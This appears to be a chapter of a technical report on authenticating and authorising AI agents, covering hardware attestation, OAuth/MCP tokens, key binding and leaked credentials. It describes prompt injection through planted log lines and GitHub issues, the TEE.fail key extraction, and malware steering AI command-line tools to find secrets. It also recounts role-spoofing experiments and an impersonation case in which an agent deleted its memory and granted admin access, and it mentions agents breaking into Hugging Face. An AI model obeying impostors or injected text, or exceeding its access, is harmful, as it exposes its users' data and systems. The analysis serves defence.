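All of these designs assume that the attestation key stays inside the chip. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, published in October 2025, that extracts the key. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

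The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. The researchers altered the kernel so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could watch, and emptied the processor's cache to force that data out to memory.

The traffic is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor signs a report, it first writes a table of precomputed values to memory. It then looks up entries in that table according to successive pieces of a secret random number k. By matching the ciphertext of each lookup to a table entry, the researchers recovered k. For signatures of this kind (ECDSA), k reveals the private key x:

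x = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod q

The numbers r and s are the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and q is a public constant. Only k was secret, so one signing operation was enough.

TEE.fail extracted an Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a server that Intel's system reported as fully up to date. With that key, the researchers could sign reports for any software, running anywhere. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature on. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5.

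Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's products aren't meant to resist such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on current processors. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside research.

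The manufacturers' position is reasonable about whether a stranger can read the memory of Calder's server in a guarded data centre. It is much weaker on attestation, because anyone who extracts one machine's key can forge reports about every other machine. An impostor could buy a server, extract its key at home, and sign a report containing Calder's measurement and H(impostor's key ‖ n₀), which Halden's rule would accept. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF draft on remote attestation, describes diversion attacks that use one compromised machine's key and lists TEE.fail among the practical demonstrations.

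Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of the system, noting that the flaw they found scored 7.5 while TEE.fail has no CVE number. The comparison is misleading because TEE.fail is a physical attack, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against. Its lack of a CVE number doesn't show how much damage it can do.

Halden's best defence is to check which machine signed the report as well as whether the signature is valid. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes three guarantees that people often treat as one: encryption of running software, measurement of that software, and custody of the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe covering custody with either evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud site or a list of individual processors known to be in safe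 places. *TEE Anchor* proposes proof that the machine belongs to an organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. Calder could give Halden a list of its processors, but would have to update it whenever its cloud provider moved the agent to another machine.

### From the agent's program to its model

A measurement of Calder's program covers the language model only if it includes the weights or the program checks them. For example, the program can hash the weights file as it loads and stop if the result differs from a digest written into its code. Since the hardware has measured that code, a matching report implies that the program performed the check. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the program must read 140 gigabytes each time the agent starts, which takes 70 seconds at two gigabytes a second.

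The program can instead accept any weights whose digest the model's developer has signed, which makes updates easier. It would then also accept an old model with known faults, unless someone had revoked that signature. Both checks require an exact match. Any further training produces a completely different digest, and so does converting the model to lower numerical precision, even though the conversion barely alters most of its answers.

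Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's report doesn't automatically cover. Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs can produce their own signed report. Halden would have to verify both reports and confirm that they come from the same computer. Chuang and colleagues broke the link between the reports with another relay, in which the host takes two computers for one. They forged the main processor's report, presented the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection.

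Many agents send requests to a model provider instead of running their own model. In that case, Calder's report could show that its program uses only that provider, but only the provider can attest which model answers. If it offers no such attestation, Halden has to trust the provider's published description of the service.

### Proofs of correct execution

Cryptography can also prove what a program did, without trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces both the output and a proof that this program computed it. Anyone with a fingerprint of the program can check the proof without seeing the private inputs. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to authenticate agents by their code. In its system, BAID, an agent proves that its operator passed a face check, that its configuration matches a record on a blockchain, and that it processed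 each turn of a conversation correctly. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn.

They measured the cost on a laptop-class Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Running the program | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
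| Conversation, turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Conversation, turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Conversation, turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The program ran for 73 milliseconds in all, and the proofs took 162 seconds, about 2,200 times as long. Halden can check the last proof in less than a tenth of a second. Amsel could tolerate a delay of 40 seconds a turn for a rare administrative job, but maintenance agents often take many turns. If proof time and size kept growing at the same rate, an agent on its hundredth turn would have spent more than an hour generating proofs and would send one of about 25 megabytes.

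These figures don't include the model. BAID treats it as a remote service and proves that the reply came over a genuine TLS connection to a named server, such as OpenAI's. The proof would still be valid if the provider quietly substituted a smaller model. Proving the model's own computation would take far more computation. At the same 2,200-fold overhead, ten seconds of computation would take about six hours to prove. This is a rough estimate, since a proof system designed for neural networks might do better, and one designed for ordinary programs might do much worse on a large model.

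The face check is also weaker than it looks. Its proof shows that two sets of facial measurements are similar while keeping both private. The agent's configuration file contains the stored set, so a thief who copied the file could apparently submit those measurements as both sets without using the camera. To rule this out, the host needs evidence from the camera or the device, which again means relying on hardware attestation.

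### Asking the model, or testing it

If a host asks an agent which model it runs, the agent's operator controls the answer. Calder's standing instructions might tell the model to use a product name, and an impostor can have any program return the expected sentence. Amsel is about as likely to get the expected answer when it is false as when it is true, so it should hardly change her mind.

Ability tests give some evidence of which model is running. Suppose the declared model answers 90 percent of a set of questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 80 percent. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 85, the substitute would pass about one time in eight, and the declared model would fail about one time in 25. With 400 questions and a pass mark of 340, the substitute would pass less than one time in a hundred.

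Behavioural tests work only if the operator doesn't try to cheat. An impostor can forward every test question to the real model and return its answers, then use something else for the job, because no hash or key ties the answers to the program that will later act on Halden's server. Even an honest agent's results vary from run to run, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that a change of configuration can alter behaviour between enrolment and action. The tests are still useful for noticing that a provider has changed a model by accident, but they can't replace a digest in a signed report.

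### What a genuine agent can still do

The maintenance agent can still obey the planted line in Halden's update log even if the hardware is genuine, the processor is on Calder's list, the program and weights match their expected values, and the report belongs to the current session. The log is data, not part of the measured program, so the planted line doesn't change the measurement, and a new report a minute later would also match. If the agent then starts a script, the original measurement may not cover the script either.

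A proof of execution would also pass verification, because the program processed the log correctly and the reply came from the right server. Lin and colleagues argue that BAID's face check prevents command injection. The check may do so when a stranger tries to operate the agent directly, but it has no effect on instructions in a file that the rightful operator's agent reads.

Even if nobody has planted anything in a model, it can pursue a goal its operator didn't intend because of how its developer trained it. If Calder missed such a tendency in testing, a model with a matching digest on Halden's server has it too. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues warn against treating successful attestation as proof that an AI agent is under effective control, which also depends on the agent's authority and on whether somebody can still intervene.

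Ganesan finds a similar limit in his own design. Someone who controls the text an agent reads can make it request actions on every service it is allowed to use, though they can't extract its keys or make it log in to a service it has no credential for.

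## Access tokens and the checks made on each request

A host usually carries out enrolment, attestation and approval once, issues the agent a token that records the result, and then checks the token on each request. The host treats anyone who can present an acceptable token as having passed the earlier checks, even if they never went through them.

### One request through OAuth

OAuth, the standard behind most of these tokens, separates four roles. Calder's agent is the client. Amsel is the resource owner, whose authority the agent borrows. Halden's login service is the authorisation server, which issues tokens. The resource server, which checks them, is the server that offers Halden's maintenance tools through MCP. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a request through the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, and Calder's agent would take the same steps:

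1. The agent asks the tool server for the update log without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a document that lists the login services it trusts.
2. The agent fetches that document, then the login service's own description, which gives its addresses and the features it supports.
3. The agent starts the same login as with a metadata document, but adds the scope it wants (read), the tool server's address and a hash of a random value v that it keeps secret.
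4. Amsel approves, and the login service sends the agent a one-time code.
5. The agent sends the code and v to the login service, which hashes v, compares the result with the hash from step 3 and issues a token.
6. The agent repeats its first request with the token attached. The tool server checks the token and returns the log.

The secret value v is part of PKCE, a method that MCP clients must use. Another program on the agent's computer might capture the code at localhost, but it can't exchange the code for a token without v. PKCE doesn't stop an impostor that starts its own login under Calder's client identifier, because the impostor chooses v itself.

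The token is often a small signed document with fields like these:

| Field | In the example | What it lets the tool server check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | `login.halden.example` | Whether it trusts the service that issued the token |
| Subject | Ruth Amsel | Whose rights apply |
| Client | `calder.example/agent.json` | Which program asked for the token |
| Audience | `tools.halden.example` | Whether the token is for this server |
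| Scope | read | Whether the token covers this request |
| Expiry | 21:00 | Whether the token is still good |

The tool server then applies a rule to each request q:

allow ⇔ Verify(pk, t, σ) = 1 and iss(t) ∈ I and aud(t) = h and now < exp(t) and need(q) ⊆ scope(t)

Here t is the token's contents, σ is the signature on the token, and pk is the login service's public key. I is the set of issuers the server trusts, h is the server's own address, and need(q) is the set of scopes the request requires.

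The server can check all of this quickly, without contacting the login service. But if Amsel withdraws the token at 20:15, a server that only reads the token will go on accepting it until 21:00. The alternative is introspection, in which the server asks the login service whether the token is still active. Halden could reasonably skip introspection for reading logs and require it for administrative requests.

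If the agent now tries to remove the former employee's account, which needs admin scope, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The agent can then start a new authorisation request, called a step-up, and Amsel decides whether to approve it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that clients should keep the scopes they asked for earlier when they step up. The new token would cover both reading the log and removing accounts, so the agent would hold admin scope while reading any line planted in the log. Halden can limit this risk by making admin tokens expire within minutes.

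Dissanayaka points out a more general weakness in OAuth, which records Amsel's consent once, although the agent may then make hundreds of calls, including some she didn't foresee. The tool server can check whether her grant is valid, but not whether she would still want a particular call.

### Bearer tokens, key-bound tokens and thieves

The token in this example is a bearer token, the default in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a thief can use it from any computer. If it lasts an hour and the thief copies it at a random moment, it will have 30 minutes left on average, enough time for 18,000 requests at ten per second. Longer jobs also use a refresh token, which the agent trades for new access tokens without asking Amsel again. MCP requires login services to replace the refresh token at each use when the client has no credentials of its own.

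Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define a way to bind a token to a key, called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The agent generates a key pair and signs a short proof when it asks for the token. The login service puts a hash of the agent's public key in the token. The agent then has to send a new proof with every request, containing:

- its public key
- the request's method (such as GET or POST) and address
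- the time and a random identifier
- a hash of the token
- a nonce, if the server has supplied one

For a key-bound token, the tool server adds these conditions to its rule:

Verify(pk_a, p, σ_p) = 1 and H(pk_a) = k(t) and H(t) = a(p) and p is recent and p matches the request

The proof is p, σ_p is its signature, and pk_a is the agent's public key. H is a hash function, k(t) is the key hash in the token t, and a(p) is the token hash in the proof. A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof with the agent's private key. The token hash matters when an agent uses one key for several tokens. If Calder's agent holds a read token for Petrie and an admin token for Amsel, a proof made for Petrie's token can't be used with Amsel's.

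The proof covers the method and address of a request but not its contents. MCP clients send every tool call as a POST request to the same address, so a proof made for a call that reads the log is also valid for one that creates an account. An attacker who found a token and a fresh proof together, perhaps in a debugging log, could send a different call while the proof still counted as recent. The server can prevent this by remembering each proof's identifier and refusing repeats. This isn't among the twelve checks Fett and colleagues require, so Halden would have to make sure its server does it.

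| What the thief has | With a bearer token | With a key-bound token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | Full use until it expires | No use, if the host checks proofs |
| The token and a recent proof | Full use until it expires | Calls to the same address for a short time, unless the host refuses repeats |
| The token and the private key | Full use until it expires | Full use until it expires |
| Control of the agent's program | Full use, including from other computers | Full use through the program, and perhaps some use later |

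The last entry says "perhaps" because an intruder inside the program can have it sign proofs dated in the future and take them away with the token. A server can prevent this by requiring its own unpredictable nonce in the proofs. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence against an intruder who uses the key through the program. They are writing about malicious scripts in web pages, but a script that the maintenance agent starts after reading the planted line may be able to use the key in the same way.

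Key binding also works only if the host enforces it. A server that does not support DPoP will probably ignore the key hash and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. A server that accepts both bearer and key-bound tokens must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof, or a thief could use a stolen one by omitting the proof.

DPoP shows that the party using the token holds the same key as the party that obtained it. Fett and colleagues stress that it doesn't authenticate the client. If an impostor persuades Amsel to approve its request, it gets a token correctly bound to the impostor's own key.

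### Audience and issuer checks

Halden also rents a ticketing service from another company, and Calder's agent logs in to both that service and the tool server through Halden's login service. Suppose an intruder takes over the ticketing service and collects the tokens that agents send it. If the tool server checks only the signature, expiry and scope, the intruder can use a ticketing token with read scope to fetch Halden's update log. The audience condition stops this because the token lists the ticketing service as its audience.

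The July revision of MCP requires the client to name the server it wants to reach, both when it asks for authorisation and when it asks for the token. It also requires the server to refuse any token that isn't meant for it. If the login service doesn't support audiences, which identify the server a token is meant for, a strict server has to verify the token's purpose some other way or refuse the agent.

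Fett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that audience restrictions had proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments, and preferred key binding as a defence against this kind of replay. Key binding stops the intruder at the ticketing service, who has no key and whose captured proofs contain the wrong address. But it can't replace the audience check. Suppose Calder's agent has admin scope on Halden's test server and only read scope on the live one. If the live server ignores audiences, the agent can present its test token there with a valid proof, since the key is its own. A planted instruction could lead it to do this, so Halden needs both checks.

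The client also has to know which login service it is dealing with. Suppose Amsel connects Calder's agent to a free tool whose login service belongs to an attacker. The agent sends her browser to that service, which forwards it straight to Halden's login service. She sees a familiar page and approves, so Halden's service sends the agent a code. The agent assumes the code came from the attacker's service and sends it there, and the attacker redeems it at Halden. This is called a mix-up attack, and PKCE doesn't prevent it because the agent sends v along with the code.

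To prevent this, the login service should include its identifier, the issuer, when it returns the code. The agent compares that identifier with the one it recorded at the start, finds Halden's where it expected the attacker's, and discards the code. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients to make this comparison whenever the identifier is present, but only recommends that login services send it. According to Dissanayaka, clients must also reject a response without the identifier if the service has advertised that it sends one. In the mix-up attack, however, the client has read the attacker's advertisement instead of Halden's, so Halden should make sure its login service always includes the identifier.

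The same revision ties stored credentials to the service that issued them. An intruder who changes the tool server's list of trusted login services (step 1) could add one of their own. An agent that stored its client secret under the tool server's name would then send the secret to the intruder. MCP clients must instead store credentials under the issuer's name, never use them with another issuer, and register again if the tool server switches issuers. An agent that follows these rules would have no credentials stored for the intruder's service. The intruder could still ask Amsel to approve a new login, but she would have a chance to notice the unfamiliar address.

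Tabata observes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. Issuer checks mattered less when a program used one login service, chosen by its developer. An agent that connects to many companies' servers, sometimes on the day its user first hears of them, gives an attacker many more chances to include a malicious one.

### Subjects and actors

The tool server may need to call another system to do its work, such as Halden's staff directory when it removes an account. MCP forbids it to pass on the agent's token, because each server that handled the token could replay it. Dissanayaka recommends that the tool server get its own credential for the second call, and describes this as a defence against the confused deputy problem. This is only partly right. If that credential has broad rights and doesn't identify Amsel, the directory can't check whether she asked for anything, and the tool server could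 still be a confused deputy.

Token exchange keeps a request tied to the user it was made for. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a request in which the tool server sends the login service the token it received and asks for a new one for the directory. The token it sends, called the subject token, identifies the person the request is for. The tool server can also send an actor token, which identifies the party that will act.

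If the login service receives only a subject token, the new token identifies only Amsel, and the directory can't distinguish the caller from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. If the login service also receives an actor token, it can issue a token that names Amsel as the subject and the tool server as the actor, which they call delegation. Halden's log would then show that Amsel made the request and the tool server carried it out.

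Actors can also nest, so the directory's token could name the tool server as the current actor and Calder's agent as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only and forbid hosts to use them in access decisions. If an unapproved subcontractor's agent had handled the job in the middle of the chain, the directory could record that but could not refuse the request because of it. The login service has to stop the subcontractor earlier, when it asks for its token. A field in Amsel's token can name the parties allowed to act for her, and the login service can reject any others.

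A token issued through token exchange is independent of the one it was exchanged for. If Amsel revokes the agent's token at 20:15, the directory's token may remain valid until it expires, unless Halden's system passes the revocation along. In one of the standard's examples, such a token lasts one minute, which makes the gap tolerable. If the login service doesn't authenticate the party asking for the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

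Companies don't yet write these tokens consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common form because existing standards provide only building blocks. Red Hat's demonstration, for example, uses token exchange but makes the agent the subject and the user the actor, the reverse of what Jones and colleagues describe. A host that followed the standard would interpret one of these tokens as a user acting for an agent, and might apply the agent's rights instead of the user's.

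### Effective permission

Once the host knows both the user and the agent, it can limit each request to what all the parties permit:

E = U ∩ C ∩ P

A request may use the set of scopes E = U ∩ C ∩ P, where U is the set the user holds, C is the set the agent may use, and P is the set the resource's policy allows at that moment. Red Hat calls this permission intersection and demonstrates it with company documents. In the demonstration, a user named Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments. Through an agent cleared for engineering and admin documents, she can reach only the engineering ones, and through an agent cleared for human resources she can reach nothing.

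At Halden, Amsel has all three scopes and Petrie, the night technician, can only read. Removing an account needs admin.

| Who asks, and when | U | C | P | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsel, while the agent has no admin scope | {read, write, admin} | {read, write} | {read, write, admin} | {read, write} |
| Amsel, after Halden gives the agent admin scope | {read, write, admin} | {read, write, admin} | {read, write, admin} | {read, write, admin} |
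| Petrie, through the same agent | {read} | {read, write, admin} | {read, write, admin} | {read} |
| Amsel, outside Halden's maintenance hours | {read, write, admin} | {read, write, admin} | {read} | {read} |

The agent can remove the account only in the second case. The login service can work out U ∩ C when it issues the token and write the result into the scope field. It can't do the same for P if the policy depends on the time or on the state of the resource, so the tool server has to check the policy on each request.

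### Agents as confused deputies

Token exchange takes work to set up, so Halden might instead give Calder's agent its own admin token and let staff send it requests by chat. Petrie asks the agent to make his account an administrator. The agent calls the tool server with its own token, which has the right issuer, audience, scope and expiry. If the token is key-bound, the proof is valid too. The server creates the new administrator, although Petrie could not have done this himself and nobody with admin rights approved it. In the formula's terms, the server has checked C and P but not U.

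Adding the user, U, helps only if the host identifies the user from something the agent can't alter, such as a token from Petrie's own login. If the agent reports "Amsel asked for this", it may be wrong or may be repeating what Petrie told it.

*Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 incident in which researchers planted instructions in an issue (a public discussion entry) on GitHub. An agent that read the issue copied the contents of its user's private repositories into a public one. Ganesan attributes the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could access.

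The intersection rule wouldn't have stopped that attack, because both the user and the agent were entitled to read the private repositories. If the agent follows the planted line in Halden's log and tries to add an administrator while working for Amsel, the request passes because U contains admin. The rule prevents a user with few rights from using the agent's broader rights, but it doesn't protect a user with many rights from malicious instructions in text that her agent reads. Halden can reduce that risk by making C and P narrower than the scope names suggest, for instance by letting the agent remove accounts but not create them.

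Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, state formally that neither authenticating an agent nor delegating authority to it implies that a particular request from it is authorised. They propose that each request carry a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent, the request and its circumstances satisfy a given policy without revealing the private details. Their prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances, and they leave open whether the action a program finally carries out is the one described in the proof. Even a complete version would accept the planted request if the policy allowed Amsel's agent to create administrators, so the policy would have to be precise enough to exclude that request.

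An attacker can also exploit an MCP server without involving a language model. Some servers act as proxies for an outside service, such as online storage, and use one client identifier there for all their own clients. Once Amsel has approved the proxy, the storage service may not ask her again. The attacker can register a client with the proxy and send Amsel a link that starts a login. If the storage service skips the question, the attacker receives the authorization code. MCP therefore requires such proxies to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding the login to the outside service.

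### How often credentials leak

These checks don't protect an agent that logs in with a static key, as many agents do. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security research firm Trail of Bits, explains that many outside services don't support OAuth, so the user has to give the MCP server a long-lived API key. Most MCP servers read the key from the command line or an environment variable, and the value often comes from a configuration file on the user's computer. The firm found this pattern in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

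Ganesan and others cite *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which reports that 88 percent of 5,205 open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53 percent rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5 percent use OAuth. The study is by Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents. Skverer's team collected the servers' repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each README file, the introductory page that developers write for users, but didn't examine the code.

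About 30 percent of the repositories were not real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. In another 26.4 percent of cases, the README mentioned credentials but the model couldn't tell what kind. Even if all of those servers used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35 percent, well below the 53 percent for static keys, so the main finding holds if the model classified the rest correctly. The study dates from October 2025, so it can't show what the July 2026 revision has changed. It also measures how MCP servers log in to the services behind them, not how agents log in to MCP servers.

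A key in a file gets copied along with the file. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that public GitHub commits in 2025 contained 28.65 million new secrets, 34 percent more than the year before. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8 percent) still worked. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 14 percent of the working secrets were PostgreSQL connection strings, which let the holder connect directly to a company's database without going through any tool server that might have checked scopes.

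GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found more than 64 percent of them still valid in January 2026. Deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't revoke it, so anyone who copied it can keep using it. An access token that lasts an hour doesn't need to be revoked after a leak, but a refresh token does.

In August 2025, the malware in the Nx attack copied such credentials, including GitHub tokens and SSH private keys, and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), the original source of Ganesan's figures, reports 2,349 secrets in 1,079 of those repositories. Its summary and Ganesan's paper describe the 1,079 as developers' machines, but GitGuardian counted repositories, and the number of machines could differ.

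About half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian tested them. On 28 August, the day after the uploads it had analysed, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in those repositories, about 35 times as many as in the first round, and 11,168 of them were still valid.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

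### Which thefts key binding stops

A stolen key-bound token is useless unless the thief also copies the key. The Nx malware collected SSH private keys, which also authenticate by signature. It could therefore have taken key-bound GitHub tokens along with any keys stored in files, but keys in a TPM would have stayed on the machine.

| Theft | Key-bound token, key in a file | Key-bound token, key in hardware |
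| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer publishes a configuration file | Stopped, unless the key is in the file too | Stopped |
| Nx attackers reuse GitHub tokens from their own computers | Not stopped if the malware copies the key | Stopped |
| A hijacked coding agent leaks the secrets around it | Not stopped if the agent can read the key | Stopped |
| Malware publishes software from the infected machine | Not stopped | Not stopped by the key alone |
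| A planted issue leads an agent to publish private files | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Every "stopped" in the table assumes that the service checks proofs and refuses a token sent without one. The third row refers to a 2026 attack from Ganesan's list, in which an attacker used a crafted title on a proposed code change to hijack several coding agents and make them leak secrets.

In the Nx case, a short expiry would have worked almost as well as hardware. The attackers made the repositories public the next day, after one-hour tokens would have expired. However, a faster thief could have used the tokens within the hour, and any stolen refresh tokens would have let the attackers get new ones.

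Ganesan judges that his design, which combines hardware keys with signed mandates and human approval, would have blocked both Nx and Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole publishing tokens and used them to spread through its victims' software packages. The hardware key alone might not have been enough to stop Shai-Hulud, because the worm ran on machines that were entitled to publish and could have tried to use the key there. The authenticator checks which program is asking, but that check might not always catch the worm, so only requiring a person to approve each publication would stop it for certain. This requirement would be awkward to meet on automated build machines, which GitGuardian found made up 59 percent of the machines in one wave of the attack.

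Malware can also prompt an agent to do the work for it. The Nx malware tried to use AI command-line tools on victims' machines to search for secrets. According to GitGuardian, it targeted such tools on 366 systems, and 95 of them wrote the requested list of files. Some of the others explicitly refused. An agent that complies with such a request can use its own key, so key binding does not protect against this.

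In the GitHub case, a stranger's comment in a public discussion led the agent to use its own token, from its user's account, so nobody needed to steal a credential.

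## Agents that accept an identity stated in words

An impostor doesn't need a credential if the agent that holds one decides for itself whom to obey. Suppose Halden runs its own agent with administrative access on the server, and staff send it requests through a chat service. One evening the agent gets a message from an account named Ruth Amsel. The sender claims that she has lost her laptop and needs a new administrator account before the nine o'clock backup. Access to the host now depends on the agent's decision, and its only evidence of the sender's identity is a name and a few lines of text.

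Neither Amsel's name nor the urgency of the request shows who wrote the message. A signature is evidence because only a holder of the private key can produce it, whereas anybody can type Amsel's name. The urgency should make the agent more suspicious. If one in 20 of Amsel's real messages is urgent, compared with half of impostors' messages, urgency multiplies the odds of an impostor by ten, which raises a 1 percent probability to about 9 percent.

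### The owner's name on a stranger's account

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an impersonation of this kind. Six OpenClaw agents ran on isolated virtual machines, with email, long-term memory, an unrestricted command line and a connection to Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its deployment. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

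The target was Ash, a Kimi K2.5 agent whose owner was Chris:

1. A researcher who didn't own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash called the requests suspicious, refused to go on, and said that such requests should go to Chris.
2. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a permanent user ID, which stays the same when the name changes. Ash noticed the mismatch and refused.
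3. Still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. The earlier conversation wasn't visible there, and Ash accepted the name and the tone as Chris's.
4. Ash then obeyed instructions to shut down, to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people, and to give someone else administrative access.

The paper's summary lists the shutdown among the orders Ash complied with, but the screenshot's caption describes Ash only as preparing a shutdown. Changing the administrator required no password. OpenClaw's instructions to the model identify the owner, and the agent can edit the files that contain those instructions, so the researcher only had to get Ash to rewrite some text.

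Ash lost its protection because it had recorded the impostor only in one conversation. If a program had put the impostor's user ID on a block list, the block would have applied in the new channel too.

### How much one case shows

Shapira and colleagues document two successful impersonations of the owner, both involving the same agent and model. In the second, after the two weeks had ended, a researcher used the same method to get Ash to email its whole contact list a fabricated accusation against a named man. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before anyone found the method, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. The results therefore don't give a success rate, which the team wasn't trying to estimate.

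The missing history may not have caused the failure, because the new channel was also private and nobody tested the two changes separately. Still, a single success matters when an attacker can easily retry, and each new channel allows another attempt. If the trick worked one time in 20, the chance of at least one success would be 40 percent in ten independent attempts and 92 percent in fifty.

Even without impersonation, the agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful, and one gave a researcher a list of 124 emails. Correctly identifying the owner therefore doesn't make an agent safe if it also obeys everyone else.

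### Putting the owner's ID in the instructions

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, next to the display name. Ash could then have compared a sender's ID with the owner's in any channel. This would stop the attack as the researcher carried it out, if the agent sees each sender's ID and checks it every time. Shapira and colleagues consider it a partial fix because it depends on Discord, and other platforms may not offer a stable ID.

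Because the model still has to apply the rule, an attacker can try to talk it into an exception. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) includes simulated attackers who claim to have lost a phone and borrowed a friend's, or who forward a forged email giving consent. One defence prompt from the simulation instructs the agent to act as "a strict state machine" and check each reply against the person's authenticated account. Ordinary code can run a state machine too, and an attacker can't persuade it to break the rule.

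The ID would also be in a file the agent can change. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes an attack that planted a backup address in the owner's profile. When the owner later asked the agent to copy some settings to "my backup location", the agent uploaded credentials to the attacker. It recognised that the credentials were sensitive but assumed the destination was approved. An attacker who planted a second owner ID could probably get a similar result.

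### Text that poses as the user

A model can also mistake a stranger's text for a message from its user. Chat software separates messages with special markers and labels each message as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ordinary text can't contain a genuine marker, so a model could always find the sender's role by looking back to the last marker.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) found that models don't reliably use role markers alone to identify who wrote a message. They also rely on writing style and on text that merely resembles a marker. The researchers put fake user messages into tool results, as an attacker could with a web page or an email. In AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, they measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the real user asked for it and when the fake user did.

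| Model | Fake as a share of real | Fake user asks | Real user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 45% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22% | 35% |

The second column measures impersonation and the third measures harm. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the malicious tasks, but it refused them equally often no matter who seemed to be asking. In a second test with harmless tasks, the fake user succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

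These rates assume that the attacker can insert any text and that no tool filters it. OpenClaw removes common markers from outside content before the model reads it, which should help against imitation markers but not against imitation style. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to imitation style than to imitation markers, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was vulnerable to imitation markers but almost never to imitation style.

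Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake markers, but this did not make it better at resisting misleading style, another kind of imitation.

Their preferred defence is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the model is treating a piece of text as tool output. The software always has the true role, so it can raise an alarm when the probe's estimate differs. The probe separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly. Asking the model who had sent the text also worked, but not when the planted text included an instruction about how to answer. Halden could use a probe only if it ran the model itself or its provider offered one.

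Neither the probe nor perfect attention to role markers would have protected Ash, because the impostor's message really was a user message. The marker gives the sender's role but doesn't identify the person. *LivePI* (2026) finds the same gap in OpenClaw's code, which passed group-chat messages to the model under the same role as the owner's messages.

### Tests that a model sets for itself

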